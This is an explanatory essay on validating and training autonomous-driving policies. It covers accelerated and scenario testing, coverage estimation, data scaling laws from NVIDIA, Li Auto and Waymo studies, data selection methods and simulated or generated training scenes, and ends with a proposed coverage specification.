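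Many dangerous actions are possible in real traffic, and it is hard to choose which to make more common in tests. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to make this choice, using only the moments that mattered for safety. They also tested a real automated car on a track, surrounded by simulated traffic. They report that the method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

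A speed-up of that size would make even 27.5 billion miles manageable, but the correction works only if developers know how often each event happens in reality. If drivers cut in dangerously once in 1,000 encounters, the estimate above is ten times too low. Events missing from the simulator never happen in the test, however many encounters it runs. Accelerated testing is therefore most convincing for common conflicts between vehicles, for which recordings provide good frequencies, and least convincing for novel situations and for fog that the simulator doesn't reproduce properly.

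### Scenario tests and ISO 21448

Another reply to RAND is that nobody should rely on mileage alone. Kalra and Paddock agree, and recommend simulation, scenario tests and pilot projects, though they expect uncertainty to remain even then. Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) treats Waymo's crash rates as one part of its safety case, alongside evidence from other methods.

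The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from a working camera. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk from known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it drives, and they search for unknown ones through further tests and road driving. They must also argue that the remaining risk from both is acceptable.

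Testing a known scenario directly can save an enormous amount of driving, because

risk per mile = how often the scenario occurs per mile × chance of a collision when it does

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in thick fog once in 10 million miles. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied tests of this scenario without a collision would show with 95 per cent confidence that the car hits the pedestrian in at most one in 1,000 such encounters, or once in 10 billion miles. Establishing the same limit by ordinary driving would take 30 billion miles without such a collision.

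The result depends on how well developers know the frequency and how closely their tests resemble real fog. It also applies only to scenarios on their list. Suppose the Good-Turing estimate is still 0.2 per cent, so that a car meets an unlisted type every 5,000 miles. If one in 10,000 of those encounters killed someone, the fleet would have one death every 50 million miles, almost twice the human rate, even if its cars handled every listed scenario perfectly. A convincing case therefore also requires evidence of how the car responds to unfamiliar situations, such as whether it slows down in time.

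### Measuring coverage automatically

Estimating coverage requires sorting the recordings into types. Yildiz and colleagues estimate that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene, which is far too slow for a large fleet. Their system, SCOUT, takes about seven seconds. They trained a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes, then used it to label 80,000 more. They trained SCOUT to reproduce those labels from features that the car's perception software had already calculated. All the scenes came from cars operated by Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company that employs several of the researchers.

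SCOUT scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 means finding every conflict and reporting no false ones. The vision-language model scored 0.84 on the same 2,000 scenes but took about ten times as long. These scores measure agreement with labels that the paper calls human but that came mostly from an automated program, so they don't show how well SCOUT matches careful human judgement. Also, if the perception software of the car being assessed missed a motorcyclist, the features may contain no trace of him, in which case SCOUT can't count the conflict.

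Automation doesn't settle how to divide driving into types either. GUARD, an earlier method that Yildiz and colleagues mention, uses continuous quantities instead of a fixed list of types, but developers still have to choose which quantities matter.

Labelling mistakes affect the rarest types most. If SCOUT wrongly reported a particular conflict in one scene in 1,000, a set of 90,000 scenes with no real examples would appear to contain 90. Mistakes can also create types that seem to appear exactly once, or hide real ones, and the Good-Turing estimate depends entirely on counting those types correctly. Checking the 2,000 single sightings in the earlier example by hand would take 330 to 500 hours, but it wouldn't find any that SCOUT had missed.

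## What more training data buys, and which data helps most

Even when developers know which situations their recordings lack, they don't know how much filling those gaps will improve a policy's driving. To find out, researchers train the same kind of network on larger and larger sets of recordings and measure how its errors fall.

### How a scaling curve works

In many areas of machine learning, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data:

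error = A × (amount of data)^(−b)

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this power law is a straight line with slope −b. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1 ÷ b) times as much data.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a paper they revised in 2025, found an exponent of 0.188 for the average distance between planned and recorded paths. With that exponent, halving the error takes

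2^(1 ÷ 0.188) ≈ 40 times as much data

Doubling the training data from about 30,000 hours of driving would reduce the error by only 12 per cent. Halving the error would take about 1.2 million hours, assuming the trend continues that far.

Many researchers get a better fit by adding a floor:

error = floor + A × (amount of data)^(−b)

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It may exist because the network is too small, because the sensors miss something important, or because people drive differently in the same situation. With a floor, each doubling of the data removes a smaller share of the error than the one before, and halving the error with more data alone may be impossible.

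### NVIDIA's tests with up to 8,192 hours

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's recordings from more than ten countries to train a network to turn camera images into a three-second path. They used ten training sets, each twice the size of the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The test recordings came from different regions, so the network couldn't score well by memorising particular streets.

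With 4,096 hours, the end of the planned path was on average 93.6 centimetres from where the human driver went. With 8,192 hours, it was 91.2 centimetres away, so 4,096 extra hours of driving bought 2.4 centimetres. The researchers estimate how much more data further improvements would take:

| Further reduction in error | Extra driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours |
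| 5% | About 273,000 hours |

The fitted curve levels off only about 7 per cent below the error at 8,192 hours, so it implies that no amount of driving data would halve the error. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because the curve fitted to the sets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the error that actually took 8,192.

The floor depends partly on the network's size. A version whose image-processing part had 24 million parameters instead of 11 million needed only about 3,000 hours of driving to match the smaller network's best result. When more data brings little improvement, a developer may therefore gain more from a bigger network than from more driving data.

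In closed-loop tests, the improvement stopped much earlier. Naumann and colleagues tested the networks in a simulator, on two motorway routes with very little traffic, and measured how far the car drove before it left the road. The distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. At 100 km/h, that means leaving the road about every 36 seconds. Altering the training images to resemble the simulator's didn't help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

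The researchers blame this partly on covariate shift. Lane keeping made up 92 per cent of their data, so extra hours added few examples of recovery.

### Li Auto's tests with 30,000 hours

Zheng and colleagues, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions, trained one network design on six datasets of human driving. The datasets ranged from 10,000 to 4 million short recordings, made with seven cameras and a lidar. On 1,300 test recordings, the error closely followed a power law with exponent 0.188. By that formula, going from the smallest dataset to the largest, which is 400 times the size, cuts the error to about a third.

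For the closed-loop test, they rebuilt 100 scenes as three-dimensional models that can show the view from wherever the policy steers the car. The total score is

0.25 × safety + 0.25 × efficiency + 0.20 × traffic rules + 0.15 × comfort + 0.15 × navigation

Zheng and colleagues found no power law here. Navigation and efficiency improved steadily with more data. The traffic-rule score rose unevenly, which the researchers connect with causal confusion and with a training loss that has no term for traffic rules. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between about 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. The researchers suspect that once a planned path is nearly right, moving it a little closer to the human driver's rarely makes it safer.

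### Waymo's tests with 447,000 hours

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Their networks receive the positions of road users, the road layout and the traffic lights rather than images. They predict the movements of eight road users together for the next 11 seconds.

The researchers trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. They increased the size of the network and the number of examples together, so their curve shows the effect of computing power rather than of data alone. They found that the best network size grows as compute^0.63 and the best number of examples as compute^0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

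The loss followed a power law with a floor. The researchers don't know whether the floor reflects real unpredictability in traffic or limits of the study, such as overlapping examples and the simplified inputs.

They then adapted the networks to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Some of the other vehicles replayed recordings, and others could react to the car. The number of failed runs fell as training compute grew, along a curve similar to the loss curve. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they would need a much wider range of compute to establish a power law for driving performance.

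### Why the closed-loop results differ

| | Naumann (NVIDIA) | Zheng (Li Auto) | Baniodeh (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most data used | 8,192 hours | About 30,000 hours | 447,000 hours |
| Input | Camera images | Camera images and lidar | Positions of road users, map, traffic lights |
| What the researchers increased | Data, with two sizes of image network | Data | Network size and data together |
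| Closed-loop measure | Distance before leaving the road | Weighted score for five qualities | Number of failed runs |
| Closed-loop result | No improvement after 256 hours | Safety gains slow down | Failures keep falling |

Much of the disagreement may come from what each team counted. In Waymo's test, a run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it went much farther or much less far than the human driver had. The last two conditions measure how closely the car's progress matches the human's, which is close to what an open-loop test measures. Waymo's test is therefore likely to agree with open-loop tests more than it would if it counted only collisions.

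The slower gains in safety that Zheng and colleagues found don't by themselves rule out a power law in the failures, because the researchers plotted scores. Suppose the maximum score is 100 and each tenfold increase in data halves the points lost, from 40 to 20, 10 and 5. The points lost follow a perfect power law, but the score rises from 60 to 80, 90 and 95 and appears to level off.

The tests also used different inputs. In the NVIDIA and Li Auto tests, the networks had to drive from computer-generated images after learning mostly or entirely from real ones, and a network may stop improving because it handles computer-generated images badly. Waymo's networks avoided this problem because they received exact positions, but the test did not measure whether more data would also reduce perception errors.

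Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo suggest that earlier studies found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared networks of different designs. That can't explain the results from NVIDIA and Li Auto, since both teams kept the basic design the same and changed the amount of data. Baniodeh and colleagues also say that Zheng's study found a power law in both kinds of test, but Zheng's revised paper reports one only in open-loop tests.

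The design of the network can itself cause a plateau. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) tested policies on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. A policy whose planner used a bird's-eye-view grid of 10,000 squares completed 36 per cent of the routes. When they cut off the sides of the grid and merged the rest into 375 larger blocks, the policy completed 57 per cent. The average path error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

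Holtz and colleagues think the detailed grid let the planner base its actions on memorised landmarks far from the car. Their final design, which also plans path and speed separately, completed 73 per cent of routes. It was trained by imitation alone, and they report that it kept improving with more data. The expert it imitated was a program with exact knowledge of the simulation, so the result may not carry over to human driving. Still, it suggests that the plateaus in the other studies aren't a fixed limit of behaviour cloning.

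The three sets of results can't be combined into one estimate of how much data a safe policy needs. Zheng's exponent relates error in metres to the amount of recorded data, while Waymo's relates prediction loss to computing power. A fair comparison would require training several designs on the same growing dataset, running both kinds of test on the same scenes, and reporting collisions separately from progress.

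### Adding rare situations

If driving performance improves slowly with the total amount of data, developers may gain more by choosing which data to add. Zheng and colleagues chose two types of situation, out of their 23, in which the network did badly. Judging by their labels, one appears to involve changing lanes towards a side road, and the other joining a main road or highway from a side road. They kept the training set at 2 million recordings but increased the number that showed these situations.

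| Situation | Recordings of it | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 m |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 m |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 m |
| Joining a main road | 643 | 0.786 m |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 m |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 m |

About 17,000 extra targeted recordings reduced the error in the first situation by a third. If the general power law applied to that situation, the same reduction would take roughly eight times as much data overall, or about 15 million extra recordings. The comparison is rough, but it shows that targeting can greatly reduce the amount of extra data needed.

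These tests were open-loop, so they don't show that the car would merge more safely. The researchers also don't report whether performance fell in the situations from which they removed recordings to make room.

Developers may not need examples of every combination of driving conditions. In another test, Zheng and colleagues removed all recordings of two situations from the training data, including steering around an obstacle on a highway. With 50,000 training recordings, the network did much worse there than in similar situations it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the gap had closed, apparently because the network could combine what it had learned about driving fast and about passing obstacles slowly.

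Recordings of other road users are also useful. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some networks only on the movements of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the recording car, leaving out the car's own path. Ten miles of these recordings helped about as much as two to three miles of a safety driver's own driving. A car in heavy traffic can record many road users at once, so it may collect useful examples faster than its mileage suggests. But all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, and nobody knows whether those from other vehicles would help as much.

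### Choosing data by its measured benefit

In Zheng's test, the researchers chose which situations to add. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, present a method called MOSAIC that makes the choice from small experiments. It has three steps:

1. The program sorts the available clips into groups, for example by city, and ranks the clips in each group by how well the current policy handles them.
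2. The developers train the policy on small amounts of extra data from one group at a time and fit a curve to the gain.
3. The program picks clips one by one, always from the group whose next clip should add the most.

The curve for each group is

gain from n clips = a × (1 − exp(−n ÷ τ))

Here a is the most the group can add, and τ sets how quickly its clips stop being useful. Suppose group A has a = 4 points and τ = 500, and group B has a = 8 points and τ = 4,000. The first clip from A adds about 0.008 points, and the first from B adds only 0.002. The program therefore takes about 690 clips from A, which add 3 points, before it starts on B. The same number from B would have added only 1.3 points. With a budget of 10,000 clips, though, B alone would add more than A's maximum of 4 points.

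Dimlioglu and colleagues began with a policy trained on 1,000 ten-second clips and used each method to select more from a pool of about 31,500. They measured the results with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which has a maximum of 100. The score is a weighted average of progress, safety margins, lane keeping and comfort, multiplied by penalties for causing collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and running red lights.

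| Method of choosing clips | Score after adding 4,000 clips | Clips needed to match 4,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.4 | 4,000 |
| Those the policy is least certain about | 73.5 | At least 8,000 |
| Coreset, which picks clips unlike one another | 83.6 | About 1,000 |
| Chameleon, which weights groups by similarity | 82.9 | About 1,560 |
| MOSAIC | 84.3 | About 720 |

The paper reports that MOSAIC needs up to 80 per cent less data than random selection. Choosing varied clips already cuts the data needed by about 75 per cent, so MOSAIC itself accounts for only part of that reduction. On a second pool, from which others had already removed most of the uneventful driving, MOSAIC cut the data needed by 60 to 70 per cent. A policy trained on 2,400 clips that MOSAIC chose from this pool matched one trained on all 4,141.

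Training on the clips that the policy was least certain about worked worse than training on clips chosen at random. A policy may be uncertain because a scene allows several good actions or because the recording is poor, and neither makes the clip useful for training.

When the researchers grouped the clips by city, those from Las Vegas, which they describe as dense urban traffic, helped least. The starting policy's biggest weakness was staying on the road, and clips from Pittsburgh's curving suburban roads probably helped more with that. The result therefore doesn't show that policies have little to learn from crowded streets. A method that selects clips by score will collect whatever raises that score, so developers who want policies to negotiate better with other drivers need a test in which those drivers also negotiate.

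MOSAIC also assumes that the benefit of one group doesn't depend on how much data comes from the others. The small training runs require extra compute, although the researchers report that total compute is lower once the dataset is large.

### How fleets find useful recordings

A fleet can't keep everything it records. Zheng's seven cameras each produce images of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. At ten frames a second and three bytes per pixel, together they produce about 1.7 gigabytes a second before compression. Developers therefore have to decide which recordings a car should save and which of those to use.

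The car can make the first selection with simple triggers. It might save the half-minute around any moment when the driver takes over or brakes hard, or when the software's plan differs greatly from what the driver does. These triggers don't need to recognise the type of situation, so they can catch types that nobody has thought of. They miss cases where both the driver and the software overlooked a danger and nothing happened.

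Developers can then search the saved recordings. Zheng and colleagues defined their 23 types using information about the route, the fixed parts of the scene, the movements of other road users and the car's own motion. A search for merges, for example, could look for a junction ahead on the route, a lane change by the car and another vehicle close behind in the new lane.

Removing near-duplicates is just as important, because otherwise recordings of the same few streets would dominate a fleet's data. Baniodeh and colleagues took 59.8 million half-minute segments from nearly 6 million drives and filtered out the invalid and repetitive ones.

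As with Waymo's long-tail dataset, such a search can miss objects that the software failed to detect, such as pedestrians in fog. Developers can find some of these objects by working backwards from later detections. If the car first detects a pedestrian 15 metres away, she was almost certainly somewhere ahead a second earlier, so they can label her in the earlier frames. They can also select recordings by weather reports and time of day, without using the car's detections.

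### Simulated recoveries

Some driving situations are too dangerous or too rare to record on the road. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates new training scenes from ordinary recordings. It converts each recorded street into a three-dimensional model made of many small coloured blobs (3D Gaussian splatting), then produces camera images from positions where the car never was.

The simulated car follows a changed path, ending up to 2 metres to the side of its recorded position, or up to 20 metres ahead or behind. Other vehicles adjust their speed in response. A second program then supplies the path that the policy should learn from there. One version of this program searches for a human-driven path that leads back towards the recording. The other uses a rule-based planner that is given the exact position of everything in the scene.

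Because the simulated car drives to its new position, the recovery examples avoid the impossible sideways jumps that come from shifting a recorded car. Tian and colleagues added up to 237,000 simulated scenes to about 100,000 real ones. They report that scores improved steadily as they added simulated scenes, with no extra real driving, and that the rule-based planner's paths were more useful than the human-like ones.

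The largest improvements were 8.6 EPDMS points on the navhard test and 2.9 on navtest. Navhard combines 244 difficult real scenes with 4,164 artificial ones made by the same blob technique as the training data, so part of its larger gain may come from training on similar artificial images. Navtest contains 12,146 real scenes, so its gain is better evidence of how much the method helps on real images, although its scenes are also easier.

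*DriveZero* (2026) reports that another policy also improved with SimScale's data. The policy scored 95.3 on an earlier version of the navtest measure, slightly above the 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. This shows that the test can no longer separate good policies from human drivers, so the higher score doesn't mean the policy drives better than people.

SimScale's street models have a fixed background and movable vehicles but, as described, no movable pedestrians or cyclists. The method adds new positions for the car on streets the fleet has already recorded, in the original light and weather.

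### Generated views of rare events

Dashcams record many rare events, but only from the front, while many driving policies need several views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the front video to estimate how the car moved, then creates the missing side and rear views with a video-generating network.

The researchers used the results to further train Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's model that writes out its reasoning, and tested it in closed-loop simulations of rare events such as roadworks and unusual vehicles.

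| Extra training | Average score (maximum 1) | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Apparently random real recordings only | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| With rare events, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| With rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Also with Waymo's rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Generated side views were nearly as useful as real ones in these tests. But most of the improvement seems to have come from the random recordings, before the researchers added any rare events. The remaining difference in collisions is also tiny. The paper mentions 53 test events, but the percentages fit a total of about 18, which would make 11.1 per cent two events and 5.6 per cent one.

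The generated side views also differ greatly from what real cameras recorded. In scenes the generator hadn't trained on, the typical pixel error was 22 to 24 per cent of the full brightness range. Large errors are expected, because the front camera didn't capture most of what was beside the car. If the policy learns equally well from invented surroundings, these tests may not depend much on what happens beside the car. A cyclist next to the car would be a harder test, because the generator has no information about whether she was there.

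Adding more rare events didn't always help. With Waymo's recordings, the scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks rose slightly, but the score at complex junctions fell from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues conclude that the added events must resemble the situations where the policy needs to improve.

The Waymo World Model, which also generates lidar data, can do more than either method. Developers could use one recording of a car stopping at a flooded road to generate versions with deeper water or a vehicle close behind. They could measure the model's value by training the same policy with and without such scenes, then comparing the two resulting policies on real events that neither was trained on.

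### Whether a generator can supply what is missing

A generator also learns from recordings, and these may lack the events that the policy needs. If they contain no dense fog, the generator cannot learn from them how fog changes a lidar signal. It might still produce convincing grey images, but a policy trained on them would learn to handle simulated fog that may differ from real fog.

Generators of synthetic driving data can learn from far more than a fleet's own recordings. The generator in OpenLongTail builds on a general video model, and ordinary video includes floods, fires and animals that few test cars have encountered. This helps generators learn what rare things look like, but it doesn't help with lidar and radar because ordinary video contains no data from those sensors. Simulated fog for training detectors has the same weakness when it leaves out false lidar points.

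Generators can also combine familiar parts in new ways, such as by placing a recorded cyclist on a recorded street at night. This could be very useful because much of the long tail consists of such combinations. But each generated scene also needs a correct action for the policy to learn. In SimScale, that action comes from a planner with hand-written rules. The planner can demonstrate how to return to a lane, but not how to obey a police officer if its rules don't cover that. Developers also can't learn from generated scenes how often an event happens on real roads.

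Researchers could test the objection by removing every foggy recording from the training data of both the generator and the policy, training the policy on generated foggy scenes, and then testing it in real fog. If it did almost as well as a policy trained on real fog, the generator would have supplied something that the remaining recordings lacked.

### A specification for coverage

The following specification combines findings from the research described so far. It isn't an existing standard, and its numbers are examples. It describes each event along four dimensions, because a dataset can cover one dimension fully but have almost no data on another.

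| Dimension | What to note for each event | What both training and test data should include |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Measured visibility, light, rain or snow, and the state of each sensor cover | Visibility under 50 metres by day and by night, low sun, and wet or dirty covers in clear air |
| Road user | Type, speed, and the distance at which the car first detected it | Children, people in dark clothes, cyclists, motorcyclists, school buses, police officers, animals and debris |
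| Interaction | Who had priority, who went first, and what hid one from the other | Merges where the other driver gives way and merges where he doesn't, people stepping out from behind vehicles, and conflicting instructions |
| Recovery from error | What the car did wrong, and how it got back to safe driving | Drifting from the lane, braking late, misjudging who will go first, and losing a sensor while turning |

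With 12 conditions, 12 types of road user, 15 interactions and 8 kinds of error, there are 17,280 combinations, too many to cover with real recordings. There are only 816 pairs, such as "low sun and cyclist" or "merge and late braking", and each event covers six of them. A developer should aim to cover every pair, then add larger combinations known to be dangerous, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van in fog. Zheng's results suggest that a network can often handle the remaining combinations without specific examples, but the school-bus failures show why conflicts between rules need their own.

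Recovery examples should come mainly from the policy's own mistakes, made in simulation or with a safety driver. Generated scenes can fill gaps in the training data, but for each condition that affects the sensors, the test data should include real recordings from the same sensors the car uses.

Test events should come from different places and dates than the training data, and an event that 40 cars recorded should count once. The tests should be closed-loop, with other road users who react. By the rule of three, 300 varied runs of an event without a failure show that the policy fails in at most about 1 per cent of such cases. Covering all the pairs takes at least 180 different events, so 300 runs of each would total at least 54,000 runs, or 450 hours of simulated driving at 30 seconds per run. Common situations need a much stricter limit than 1 per cent, and therefore many more runs.

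Developers should report the failure rate for each pair as well as the average, since a policy can raise its average while getting worse in fog. They can then use small training runs, as MOSAIC does, to find which recordings reduce the worst failure rates. If more examples of a situation stop helping, the cause is probably the sensors, the network or the training method, and driving to collect more would waste money. If there are too few real recordings to test a condition at all, the operator should exclude that condition from the operational design domain until there are enough.
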